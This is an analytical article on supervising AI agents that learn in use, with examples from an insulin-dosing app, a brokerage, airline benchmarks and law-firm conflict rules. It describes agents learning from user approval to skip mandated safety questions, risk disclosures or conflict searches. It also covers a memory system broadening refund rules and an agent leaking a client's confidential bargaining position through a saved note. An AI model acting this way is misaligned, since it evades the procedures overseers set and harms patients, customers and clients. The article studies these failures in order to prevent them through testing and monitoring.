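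This should reassure a compliance officer, because the agent never collects evidence in favour of the forbidden action. The risk comes when somebody relaxes the rule, because Thompson sampling tends to try actions whose value is uncertain, and the agent is still as uncertain about the forbidden one as when it started. A one-day exception could be enough for it to try the action, please the customer and learn from the result. The broker should therefore treat any loosening of the filter as a material change, and switch off learning during temporary exceptions.

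FABLE can also write a preference it has learned into memory that the language model reads, which Jin and colleagues call promotion. It does this only when the evidence is strong enough to keep the chance of ever recording a false preference below a chosen level, such as 5%.

That safeguard protects against mistakes about what the user likes, but the customer really does dislike disclosures. If the filter covers only some orders, the agent can compare working with and without confirmation on the rest and record that the customer prefers none. The language model would then read that note when handling risky orders too. Designers can prevent this because FABLE promotes only preferences from a list they fix in advance. They should leave out any preference about a mandated step, even if that step is optional elsewhere.

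### Results in simulated customer service

Jin and colleagues tested FABLE on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with working tools, in four areas: airlines, retail, telecoms and banking. In each area, FABLE learned from 20 tasks, then did 20 test tasks with learning switched off. The researchers ran the experiment three times, giving 240 test episodes for each method. Each simulated user wanted either concise replies with the outcome first or more explanation.

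Personalised reward is a weighted sum of task performance (0.75) and alignment (0.25), minus a small penalty for the chosen action. Alignment measures how well the amount of detail suited the user.

| Measure | Language model alone | With FABLE | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised reward | 0.563 | 0.640 | +0.077 (0.027 to 0.127) |
| Alignment | 0.435 | 0.717 | +0.281 (0.210 to 0.354) |
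| Task success | 0.608 | 0.625 | +0.017 (−0.046 to 0.079) |

Alignment accounts for about 0.07 of the gain in reward (0.25 × 0.281), so nearly all of the improvement came from giving users the amount of detail they wanted. The effect on task success is unclear, because the interval does not rule out a loss larger than the 2 percentage points the researchers had decided beforehand to accept. Success fell from 85.0% to 73.3% on airline tasks and rose from 48.3% to 61.7% on telecoms tasks. Each figure comes from only 60 episodes, so chance may explain much of both changes.

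Most of the benefit came from starting with the user's profile. A version of FABLE that had this profile but never updated it reached an alignment of 0.693, achieving over nine-tenths of the full version's gain. For a preference this simple, a firm could get nearly all of the benefit by asking users what they want when they sign up. Learning during use may matter more for preferences that people can't easily describe, but this experiment did not include any.

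The experiment did not test the filter either, and Jin and colleagues list "dynamic risk filtering" among the things it does not establish. The case for the filter rests on the mathematics, which guarantees only that FABLE will select a permitted action.

The language model may not carry out the action FABLE selects. In this test, FABLE's choice was added as a line of text at the end of the model's prompt, and a model can fail to follow its prompt. In a smaller experiment, the researchers separately recorded whether FABLE selected a search tool and whether the model used it. A broker would therefore also need a runtime check in the order system.

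### When the conversation gets the facts wrong

A dose calculator can follow the clinician's plan exactly and still give a dangerous answer if it receives the wrong facts. For a product like UpDoc, Innolitics considers this a bigger risk than the language model inventing a dose. A patient might say, "I was a bit shaky earlier, but I'm fine now." If the conversation software records no symptoms, that remark won't trigger the plan's safeguards.

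Even a small error rate would matter. Suppose a patient reports a real problem before one dose in 200, and the software misses one such report in 50. It would then calculate one dose in 10,000 from false information. With 1,000 patients taking one dose a day, that would happen about every ten days.

Learning could make it happen more often. If the conversation software shortened the safety questions to "Everything OK today?" for a patient who likes quick exchanges, the dose calculator would still receive an answer in the right format and pass all its tests. So the wording of the questions is part of the procedure too, and the separate software should supply it. The agent could still adapt its greeting, its explanations and when it sends reminders.

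Innolitics recommends turning free conversation into structured fields, with checks, confirmations and a log. For example, the patient might see "Shakiness: yes, earlier today" on the screen and confirm it before the calculation. Blood-sugar readings can bypass the conversation, because UpDoc also accepts them from a connected meter or continuous monitor. Its PCCP requires data from alternative sources to match manually entered values exactly, which suits numbers but not a description like "a bit shaky", which has no exact value to check against.

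Instructions can also change when they are relayed to the patient. The plan might require UpDoc to tell someone to seek medical attention, but a language model that had learned to be reassuring might instead suggest mentioning the problem at the next appointment. The FDA's documents do not explain which component writes the final wording. It is safest for the app to display fixed text that the language model can't edit and let the agent answer questions about it.

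UpDoc's lock limits the damage from a softened message, because the software will not issue a new dose whatever the agent says. But it can't stop the patient from taking the old dose again or ignoring a symptom that needed urgent care. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that physicians are still double-checking the system during its first deployments. They will need to compare some conversations with the recorded facts, because a missed symptom would not show up in a log of correctly calculated doses.

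### Who supplies the filter

Someone has to decide what the separate software should require, and in UpDoc the clinician does this for each patient. Vakili describes the result as "neatly bounded", but how well the bounds work depends on the clinician's plan. If the clinician sets the blood-sugar target too low, the software will still follow it. The default 20% limit would slow the increase in dose, and the maximum dose would eventually stop it, but neither would correct the target.

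For the law partner, the firm could set its software to block a new matter until it has a record of the conflict check. The agent could then learn how the partner likes the form filled in, but no saved instruction would let it skip the search. This works well because the software can easily check whether the search has taken place. It can't determine whether the partner has properly considered the results, because that is a matter of judgement.

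Requirements can also conflict. If one rule requires a long warning and another limits message length, the filter may remove every action, which would violate the regret proof's assumption that at least one remains. Designers should always leave the agent the option of stopping and handing the case to a person.

The separation has helped UpDoc so far, but commercial pressure may weaken it. Innolitics thinks the narrow design is probably why the FDA accepted a 510(k) instead of requiring De Novo review, the route for new kinds of device. DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) reports the Nixon Law Group's view that separating the language model from the clinical decisions makes validation easier. Steptoe, however, expects later companies to give the model a little more of the decision with each new product.

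In September, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, had chosen it to lead the development of an autonomous clinical AI system. ARPA-H plans to work with the FDA on a regulatory framework for patient-facing clinical AI through a heart disease programme. If future agents choose treatments as well as discuss them, their makers can no longer rely on a separate dose calculator for safety and will have to show that the language model itself makes sound decisions.

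## The case for supervising agents that keep learning

Supporters of supervision argue that when an agent's work is open-ended, no maker can fully specify or test the agent beforehand. A separate dose calculator works for insulin because a clinician can write down the dosing rule, but nobody can list every way a patient might describe chest pain, or every sensible reply.

Doctors pass exams, practise under supervision, get a licence and are reassessed later, although nobody has tested them on every case they will meet. They also keep learning, and they don't need a new licence each time they change their minds about a drug. Lawyers have a duty to supervise their assistants. Supporters of supervision would treat agents in much the same way, by examining them, watching them at work and examining them again.

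The fullest official treatment of this idea is the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026. The FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper proposes no policy change, and the agency leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

The paper concerns generative AI in general, not only devices that learn from their users, but the agency expects these devices to change while in use. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists changes to models, prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails "and other components". An agent's notes about a patient would presumably count as such a component, since they enter the model's context alongside the prompt.

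### Two axes of risk

The FDA is considering a grid for judging how risky a software function is. One axis measures how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels: providing information without directing anyone to act, providing information that directs someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The other axis measures the harm from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

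Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low on the risk grid, while advice on adjusting long-acting insulin is high, even though the software only informs the patient. When software acts without a doctor, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

An agent can move along the first axis while patients use it. The FDA notes that a conversation may begin with general information and become more directive, so it is considering assessing devices over realistic conversations. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make directive advice less directive. An agent with a memory could also become more directive over several months. If a patient rewards blunt answers, an agent that used to explain how insulin doses work may eventually just name a dose. A maker would therefore need to test the agent over realistic histories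 of use as well as realistic conversations.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, which considers the probability and severity of harm. As a device becomes more autonomous, people have fewer chances to catch its mistakes, so harm becomes more likely.

The grid is still incomplete. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not specified how much evidence each region would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports having two axes but asks for objective criteria for placing a device on them. It also warns that abrupt boundaries would tempt makers to design around the boundary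 instead of the risk. An adaptive agent could also cross a boundary without anyone having designed it to.

The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it. The FDA is considering this because patients may be less able than professionals to recognise a wrong answer. That concern is stronger for an agent that learns, because a patient who misses a mistake also teaches the agent through their reactions.

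### An exam for the device

The FDA has proposed a testing method called competency-based evaluation. It starts with benchmarking, which means running the device through a large set of test cases outside patient care. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), there are ten elements: three on safety, four on clinical proficiency, two on whether performance holds up across different wordings and groups of patients, and one on agents. The maker would choose the elements that suit the device's intended use and risk, and would test the finished device rather than the foundation model (the general-purpose language model underneath) on its own.

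One safety element tests whether the device stays in scope. Testers try to draw it away from its task with hostile prompts, instructions hidden in its input, emotional manipulation and long conversations that gradually change the subject. For example, a tester might beg the insulin agent to skip the safety questions just this once because dinner is getting cold. A device also fails if it refuses too much.

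The element on agents covers whether the device plans within its safety limits, recognises when a tool returns an error, and stops for a human check before doing something irreversible. This comes closest to testing a mandated procedure, because the agent has to stop at the right moment even if it could finish the task without stopping.

Real patients can put pressure on an agent gradually. The diabetes patient never begs or tricks it, but is slightly impatient on two hundred consecutive mornings. A tester who starts each case with an empty memory will miss this effect, so the maker could pass the exam with a configuration that no patient still has after the first month. To avoid this, the maker would have to run the exam with difficult memories already in place, as the brokerage agent's validator would.

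After benchmarking comes clinical confirmation, for which the FDA describes five methods, in order of increasing rigour:

1. running the device on records of real patients' inputs
2. shadow deployment, in which the device works on live cases but nobody providing care sees its output
3. conversations with trained actors
4. review of real cases by clinicians
5. a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and may be a randomised trial

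A prospective study might not be necessary for every device, but the two cheapest methods, shadow deployment and old records, are poor tests of agents that learn from approval. In shadow deployment, the patient never sees the agent's reply and so cannot be pleased or annoyed by it, which leaves the agent nothing to learn from. Old records have the same problem. Actors could test learning better if they came back for twenty sessions and complained about the questions every time.

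### The average clinician is the wrong standard for a mandated step

For the many medical questions that have no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". DHInsights notes that it is unclear how a comparison with the average clinician would fit with legal liability for harm.

Comparing an agent with a typical clinician sets too low a standard for a mandated procedure. If the median nurse asks about low blood sugar at 80% of the visits where the doctor's plan requires it, an agent that asks at 85% would do better than the nurse but still violate the plan at about one in seven of those visits. Doctors and nurses may not skip a required check because they are good at the rest of their work, and an agent should not be allowed to either. The maker could compare the agent's explanations with those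 of a typical clinician, but it would have to test the required questions against the plan.

The Chamber rejects the term "competency" because it could suggest that a system has general, human-like ability. It wants tests of particular tasks, such as gathering relevant information or recognising when a patient needs more urgent care. Such tests would suit mandated steps better, since each step could have its own test and pass mark.

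Lenz raises a more basic objection, that the FDA does not discuss how to write design requirements for a device whose outputs vary and may keep changing. A maker normally takes its pass marks from those requirements. For the insulin agent, they are easy to write for the safety questions, which the doctor's plan already lists, but much harder to write for the quality of a conversation about diet.

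### Three ways of watching

Once the device is on sale, the FDA would consider three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and looking for drift. Each kind would catch different failures in the insulin agent.

Re-benchmarking means running the original tests again and comparing the results with thresholds set in advance. It is good at finding changes that affect every patient, such as a new model that handles unusual symptoms badly, but it will miss what the agent has learned from one patient unless the tests include the agent's memory of that patient, or a similar memory.

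Clinicians who read an agent's real conversations can find failures that nobody thought to test for. A reviewer might notice that the agent has shortened its safety questions to "All good today?" Reviewers are more likely to catch a rare failure if they read more conversations, but most of what they read will be harmless.

Drift monitoring checks for deterioration caused by changes in the patients, the data or the model's components. Suppose patients used to report a symptom before one dose in 200 and now report one before one dose in 400. They may be healthier, or the agent may have become worse at asking. A maker that counts only reported symptoms could mistake worse questioning for better health, so it should also count how often the agent asks each question in the approved wording.

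The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work. It would also consider language models as judges in benchmark tests, if they are as independent of the maker and the model's developer as human judges must be. Innolitics, which has promoted this idea since 2024, suggests having people label 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, then using those labels to prepare a model to judge the rest. This would make it feasible to check every conversation for a missing question. But the supervising model should not learn from the same patients' approval, or it may learn to accept the agent's omission of questions that patients dislike.

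### Less evidence before sale, more after it

The most controversial part of the paper is its eighteenth question, in which the FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more thoroughly after launch.

Innolitics considers this the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a study before launch measures one version on one group of people, months before anyone buys the product or the company earns anything from it. Monitoring covers the patients who actually use the device and can find failures nobody could have predicted. Innolitics proposed this trade at an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024. It sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

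The case for supervision is stronger for an agent that keeps learning than for one that doesn't, because no study before launch, however large, can measure what a patient will teach the agent next year.

However, monitoring finds a failure only after it has reached patients. People in a clinical trial have agreed to take part and researchers watch them closely, whereas the first thousand customers of a new device may not know that they are providing the missing evidence. Once a failure is found, the maker still has to repair it. If every agent has learned something slightly different, the maker may need to inspect thousands of memories to find which other patients have lost the same safeguard.

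Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with the trade. In guidance on its more demanding routes to market, the agency's device centre has suggested that data collected after approval could settle remaining questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept this in practice. The quality rules are another obstacle, because they require makers to verify a released device again when its design changes, and a device can drift without any distinct change. Lenz thinks the rules may need updating.

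The trade seems reasonable where failures show up quickly and do little harm. If an agent learns to explain things too briefly, a reviewer will notice and the patient can ask for more. The trade seems much less reasonable if the agent learns to skip a question about fainting. The answer matters perhaps once in several hundred doses, and by the time monitoring reveals that the agent no longer asks, someone may already have taken a dangerous dose. The FDA's second axis measures the severity of harm, so it could be used to draw this line.

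### Which changes need permission

The FDA also asks which later changes a maker should be able to handle alone. The options range from documenting a change in the company's own quality system, through following a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), to waiting for the agency's authorisation. The maker could retest a changed device on the same capabilities and compare the results with those from before launch.

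Under this approach, the importance of a change would depend partly on how it affects the device's behaviour. That suits learned changes, which often have no new specification to compare with the old one. It does not settle when to run the tests, though. A company knows when it has released a new version, but an agent might save an important note and use it within hours, before anyone knows that something has changed.

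### When someone else updates the model

Many device makers will use a foundation model from another company, which may update it. An update can change how the device behaves even if the maker has changed nothing, and it can go unnoticed because the new model may keep the old name. The FDA asks how makers should detect such updates and assess their effects.

A medical device that automatically used the latest GPT-4o would have become more agreeable as soon as OpenAI released a more flattering version of the model, which is dangerous in software that has to ask unwelcome questions.

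Stored memories make the problem worse, because the new model will read notes that the old one wrote. Under the old model, "patient likes quick check-ins" might have led only to shorter greetings. The same note might lead the new model to skip questions, even though neither the note nor the maker's code has changed. After an update, the maker should therefore test the new model with a range of real or realistic memories.

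Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as ways to deal with updates. Innolitics recommends that makers negotiate advance notice of changes and version pinning, where the supplier keeps providing one fixed version. In October 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to detect an unannounced change. A good enough nightly test would detect the change within about a day, but patients would still use the changed model until then. Pinning prevents unannounced changes, at least until the supplier retires the old version.

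The FDA also suggests a voluntary master file, in which the developer of a foundation model would give the agency confidential information about the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. As Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes, filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. A developer with many other customers may not think that a few medical ones justify the effort of filing.

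### The comments and what has happened since

The comment period closed on 19 October. More than 500 comments offered competing advice on how to regulate these devices, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers wanted the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance. They argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight.

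The providers' position could make supervision expensive. Somebody has to read the samples, and the FDA asked how to divide the monitoring among makers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies. If clinicians decline the responsibility, makers will have to pay independent clinicians to read the samples. Learning also makes it harder to separate the maker's responsibility from the doctor's, as the providers want to do. When a doctor's corrections have taught an agent to leave something out, the maker can fairly point to those corrections, and the doctor to the maker's decisions about what the agent could learn.

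The disagreement predates the paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported in January 2025 that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, thought the FDA already had sufficient powers, while the American College of Radiology thought the agency needed to update its procedures. Responses to an earlier FDA request for comments on monitoring AI devices in real use were similarly split. According to MedTech Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies opposed new requirements.

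The FDA has not yet announced a decision. A spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the paper would "inform the development of future guidance". On 3 November, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) still described the policy as one the agency planned to develop. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA took more than five years from its discussion paper on change plans to final guidance, although it had authorised the first such plans by 2020.

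Supporters of supervision can point to a long record of supervising doctors, but not yet to one of supervising medical agents that learn.

### When the written rules are wrong

The FDA's approach leaves people in control of the agent's instructions. A bolder proposal is that the agent should also improve its understanding of the rules, because written rules contain mistakes and omissions. These flaws are also a problem for runtime checks, since a check built from a flawed rule will enforce the flaw.

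*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from airline customer service. The written rules let an agent offer compensation if an eligible customer complains about a delayed flight and wants to change or cancel it. The airline meant to compensate eligible customers for the delay whether or not they changed their plans. An agent that follows the text will refuse compensation to an eligible customer who only reports the delay.

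They describe the problem with two functions. For each situation σ and action a, the written rules π_spec either permit or forbid the action, and so do the organisation's real requirements π_req. The gap is the set of cases where the two disagree:

Gap = {(σ, a) : π_spec(σ, a) ≠ π_req(σ, a)}

An agent can fail by breaking the written rules, or by following them in a case where they give the wrong result. Most memory systems address only the first kind of failure. They can make the second kind worse, because an agent that saves a mistaken refusal as a success will repeat it.

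PolicyBank keeps a separate entry for each thing a tool can do. Cancelling a booking, for instance, may need one entry for insured passengers and another for passengers who do not qualify. Each entry states when it applies, what the agent must check, who is eligible and what to do. A last field records how the agent's current reading differs from the original text. The agent looks up the relevant entries as the conversation changes subject.

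After each task, a second language model, the Policy Agent, reads the conversation and a tester's feedback, then adds an entry to the memory, revises one or makes no change. The feedback is a pass or fail, normally with an explanation such as "compensation should be offered regardless of modification intent". The Policy Agent's instructions also include common kinds of gap in the rules, so that it considers whether the rule was at fault before blaming the agent's reasoning.

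### How the researchers made the gaps

Choi and colleagues started from τ-bench, an earlier form of the customer-service benchmark on which Jin and colleagues tested FABLE. Auditors had found tasks in which the benchmark's answer key contradicted its written rules. Choi and colleagues treated the key as what the company really wanted and the rules as the mistake, whereas the usual remedy is to correct the key. They examined tasks that four leading models consistently failed and found three kinds of gap.

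| Kind of gap | Written rule | What the answer key requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scope | Travel insurance refunds cancellations for health or weather reasons | Refunds for other legitimate, unforeseen reasons too |
| Missing exception | Customers may exchange an item only for a different version of the same product | An identical replacement if the item was defective |
| False dependency | Compensation for a delay if the customer wants to change or cancel | Compensation whether or not the customer wants to change anything |

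Each affected task had three "sister tasks": a simpler version, one with a different customer or booking, and a harder one with distractions. The airline had 21 sister tasks and the shop had 9. The agent got these immediately after the original task, to test whether it could apply one correction to new cases.

### What the 82% means

The best-known result comes from the airline tasks, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the agent. It passed 1% of the sister tasks without a memory and 74% with PolicyBank. When the researchers supplied their own corrected wording of the rules, which they call the human oracle, it passed 90%. PolicyBank therefore closed

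(0.74 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) ≈ 82%

of the gap. Choi and colleagues describe existing memory methods as achieving near-zero success, but this is true of only two of the three they tried, Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory, and only in this setting. The third, ReasoningBank, also learns from failures and did better.

| Share of sister tasks passed | No memory | ReasoningBank | PolicyBank |
|---|---|---|---|
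| Airline, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Shop, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Shop, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

PolicyBank did clearly better in all four settings, but the test had only 30 sister tasks, so the exact figures may not hold for other rules. Stronger models have appeared since, but they would not necessarily close these gaps without feedback, because following the text as written leads to the wrong answer.

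Compliance also depends on consistency, because an agent that applies a corrected rule one day and fails to apply it the next is not much use to a compliance department. One measure of consistency is how often an agent passes the same task on all four of four attempts. On the airline tasks with Gemini, PolicyBank did this for 48% of the sister tasks, against 87% for the human oracle, closing only about 55% of the gap.

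A deeper problem with using these results in medicine, finance and law is that the text of a rule often has authority of its own. In the benchmark, the researchers could decide that the answer key was right and the text was wrong. But if a regulation lists two grounds for an exception, an agent that concludes it also covers "similar reasons" has broken the rule. PolicyBank is better suited to a firm's own procedures, where someone at the firm can say what was intended.

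### If the corrections came from users

The corrections in this experiment came from testing before deployment. Choi and colleagues assume a trusted developer or quality engineer who knows what the organisation wants, and they leave noisy or hostile feedback to future work. The experiment gives several reasons for a firm not to let customers do the correcting, even if that would save money.

First, users rarely explain themselves well. When the researchers gave PolicyBank only pass-or-fail feedback, its score on the airline's sister tasks fell from 74% to 31%, and it passed no single task on all four attempts. It also became less consistent on the original tasks than an agent with no memory. This feedback was accurate, and a customer's thumbs-down can't be expected to be as reliable.

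Users also complain mainly about mistakes that go against them. Suppose an airline's agent wrongly refuses 20 refunds and wrongly grants 20. A tester can report all 40 errors, but customers will report many of the refusals and almost none of the grants, so nearly every revision based on their reports will loosen the rules.

One of PolicyBank's revisions shows why supervision matters. After a correction about travel insurance, the Policy Agent broadened its reading of the rule so far that the agent allowed an ineligible voluntary cancellation. The tester's feedback on that task led the Policy Agent to distinguish unforeseen reasons for cancelling from voluntary ones. Without the tester, the broader reading would have stayed in memory, because a customer would have had no reason to object to an undeserved refund.

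Explanations from users would not solve this, because users can make a persuasive case for what they want. The law partner could tell the agent that the firm never meant the conflict check to cover existing clients. This sounds like the kind of missing exception the Policy Agent is instructed to look for, but it would be a bad exception, since a new matter for one existing client may be against the interests of another. The brokerage customer could say that the risk disclosure has nothing to do with index funds, which sounds like a false dependency. In each case, the agent would save a preference as an interpretation of the rulebook, which would look far more official than "user skips warnings".

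PolicyBank could be used more safely to propose rule changes for a compliance officer to review. Each entry records when it applies, who is eligible and how it departs from the written text, which is most of what the officer needs to judge a proposed change. After the partner's complaint, the agent could draft an entry and send it to whoever owns the conflict rule, while still requiring the search. Someone with a genuine exception would have to wait for an answer. If the officer accepts the draft, the firm must also change the runtime check, or the agent will keep proposing actions that the check blocks.

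## When the client's wishes are part of the rule

All four approaches assume that somebody can sort users' preferences from mandated procedures before an agent starts to learn. Lawyers would find that difficult, because many of their procedures exist to find out what the client wants. A lawyer breaks a rule by settling a case without asking the client, or by asking and then ignoring the answer. If a client tells an agent "I'd rather settle", the wish is more than a matter of taste, because the rules require the agent to heed it.

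American lawyers work under state rules based on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation. States have changed the wording in places, but most divide authority between lawyer and client in much the same way.

### What a client may decide

Rule 1.2(a), reprinted in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), requires a lawyer to abide by the client's decisions about the objectives of the representation and to consult the client about the means. The client decides whether to settle and, in a criminal case, how to plead. The comment published by the Minnesota Legislature limits this authority to what the law and the lawyer's professional obligations allow. A lawyer may not assist conduct the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent.

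Means are harder to divide between lawyer and client. The D.C. Bar tells lawyers to take responsibility for technical and tactical questions, but to defer to the client about expense and about harm to other people. It also concedes that objectives and means cannot always be separated. Suppose a client often complains about costs, and the firm's agent learns to propose fewer expert witnesses. The agent is deferring to the client about expense, but it is also making a tactical decision that belongs to the lawyer.

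A client can release the lawyer from some other duties, but only by informed consent. Rule 1.6 forbids lawyers to reveal information about a representation without that consent, unless the work implies permission or an exception applies, such as preventing a death. According to the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.7 Conflict of Interest*, a lawyer has a conflict involving a current client if representing that client would be directly adverse to another, or if there is a significant risk that the lawyer's other responsibilities or personal interests would materially limit the work.

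A client's consent does not resolve every conflict of interest. The New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.7 Conflicts of Interest* lists consent as the last of four conditions for representing a client despite a conflict. The lawyer must also reasonably believe that every affected client will get competent and diligent representation, the law must not prohibit the representation, and one client must not be suing the other in the same proceeding.

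A client cannot waive a lawyer's duty of candour to the court under rule 3.3. The lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement to a judge, and must point out a controlling decision that goes directly against the client if the other side has missed it. An agent that remembered "leave out cases that hurt us" would have recorded the client's wish accurately, but following it could lead the lawyer to break the rule.

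| Matter | Who can decide | What an agent may safely learn |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement or plea (1.2) | The client, after advice | How the client likes offers explained, but not what the answer will be |
| Revealing confidences (1.6) | Usually the client, by informed consent | Which disclosures the client approved, and to whom |
| Most conflicts (1.7) | Every affected client, if the lawyer may properly ask | Where the firm keeps the signed consents |
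| Candour to the court (3.3) | Nobody | Layout and citation style |

### What an agent must record before it relies on a waiver

The Model Rules define informed consent as agreement to a proposed course of conduct after the lawyer has adequately explained its material risks and the reasonable alternatives. Under the comment on this definition, lawyers generally may not assume consent from silence. Most of what an agent learns by watching people therefore does not count as consent. For example, a client who has received ten emails about a possible conflict and objected to none of them has not waived the conflict.

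The order of the steps also matters. Under the comment in *Ohio R. Prof'l. Cond. 1.7*, the lawyer first identifies the clients, determines whether a conflict exists, decides whether the rule bars the representation, and judges whether the lawyer can serve all the clients competently. The lawyer consults the clients and obtains their consent only after these steps, so an agent that starts from something a client said has skipped them.

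Suppose a firm represents a manufacturer, Birch, in a dispute over a lease. Another company, Alder, asks the same firm to handle the sale of its business to Birch. The two matters are unrelated, but in the sale the firm would be negotiating against its own client, so it needs consent from both. Alder's chief executive writes, "Fine by me, go ahead." Before relying on that, the agent would need a record like this one:

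| What to record | In this example |
|---|---|
| The conflict | Acting for Alder against Birch in the sale |
| Whether clients may waive it, and who decided | Yes; the firm's conflicts partner, with reasons |
| What the firm explained | The risks to each client, and the option of hiring another firm |
| Who consented | A person with authority to bind Alder, and another for Birch |
| Written confirmation | The date of each document and where the firm keeps it |
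| Scope | This sale only, and not any later lawsuit about it |
| Current status | In force, revoked, or under review because the facts changed |

The chief executive's email helps with part of one row. An agent could collect the dates and documents, but a lawyer has to decide whether the clients may waive the conflict and make sure they understand it.

The agent also can't explain the problem to Alder without Birch's permission, because that would reveal that the firm is advising Birch on a lease dispute, information that rule 1.6 protects. If Birch refuses, and Alder can't make an informed decision without that information, the firm can't properly ask Alder to consent. An agent that had learned to give full explanations because its users liked them could breach one client's confidentiality while seeking the other's consent.

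A client can revoke consent later, so somebody has to keep the status of a saved waiver up to date. The waiver should also be saved with its context, because a note reading only "Alder doesn't mind conflicts" would be as careless as one reading "do not ask for confirmation".

Some software already treats waivers differently from preferences. Anthropic's *matter-intake*, a skill in an open-source collection for legal work, describes waivers as rare. It records that a waiver exists, who signed it and where it is, and leaves the drafting to people. A firm should also have it record the waiver's scope, because a waiver signed for the sale does not cover a lawsuit, even if the signature is genuine.

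### The skipped conflict check

The law partner who always skips the conflict check is not a client and can't waive a conflict on a client's behalf. But parts of the check can follow the partner's preferences.

The partner may dislike typing the parties' names, reading a long report, or stopping in the middle of other work. The agent can learn these dislikes, and it could take the names from the draft engagement letter, run the search in the background and show only the possible matches. This might remove most of the irritation while keeping the search.

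Firm procedure covers which database to search, who reviews the matches, and whether the search must finish before the firm issues a matter number. The firm could change this procedure, for instance by requiring only a short search when a new matter for an existing client involves no new parties. But the people responsible for the firm's procedures would have to make that decision for everyone, and a year of skipped checks does not amount to such a decision. If the partner is one of those people, the partner can propose the change in that role, and the firm can record it as a change of procedure.

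The underlying duty is to avoid representing clients whose interests conflict, except as rule 1.7 allows. Under the Model Rules' comment, lawyers should adopt reasonable procedures for finding conflicts, suited to the size and type of firm, and ignorance does not excuse a lawyer who has no such procedures. The duty therefore requires a procedure that works, though not necessarily this particular search.

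The partner's confidence is a poor substitute for a conflict search. Rule 1.10 generally extends one lawyer's conflict to the whole firm. If 200 lawyers each have 40 clients of their own, the firm has 8,000 clients, and the partner can't know them all. Skipping the search also makes a valid waiver impossible, because clients can't give informed consent to a conflict nobody has found.

Anthropic's intake skill handles this case with a status for the conflicts check. If nobody has run the check, the skill stops without creating the matter's files. If the check is pending, it goes ahead but keeps flagging the matter as unresolved, which some firms would find too lenient. However, if the partner can type "cleared", or the agent fills that in because the partner's matters have always been cleared before, the skill will go ahead without a search. The firm should therefore have its conflicts database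 supply the status.

### How learning crosses an ethical wall

Law firms use ethical walls, also called screens, to stop confidential information from passing between lawyers whose clients have conflicting interests. It is fairly easy to restrict who can open a file, but harder to restrict what an agent has already learned from it.

Suppose a lawyer negotiates a software contract for Alder. Alder's opening position is to limit its liability to 12 months of fees, but it tells the lawyer in confidence that it will accept 24. After the deal, the lawyer's AI agent saves the note "24 months is usually acceptable", which doesn't name Alder and reads like drafting advice. A year later, a colleague at the firm represents one of Alder's customers in a similar negotiation with Alder, and the agent suggests holding out for 24 months. The colleague is now using Alder's confidential bargaining position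 against it without ever having opened its file.

In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), its first ethics opinion on generative AI, the ABA warned that a tool that learns from what lawyers enter could reveal one client's information to lawyers on other matters, including people an ethical wall should keep from seeing it, even if only the firm uses the tool. It therefore told lawyers to get the client's informed consent before entering client information into a self-learning tool that poses this risk. A general clause in the engagement letter is not enough, because the client needs to know what kinds of information are at risk and how others might use that information.

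The ABA was mainly concerned with tools that train on their users' input. Many vendors now promise not to train models on clients' data. That promise would not have protected Alder, because the agent passed on the secret in a one-line note, without any change to its model.

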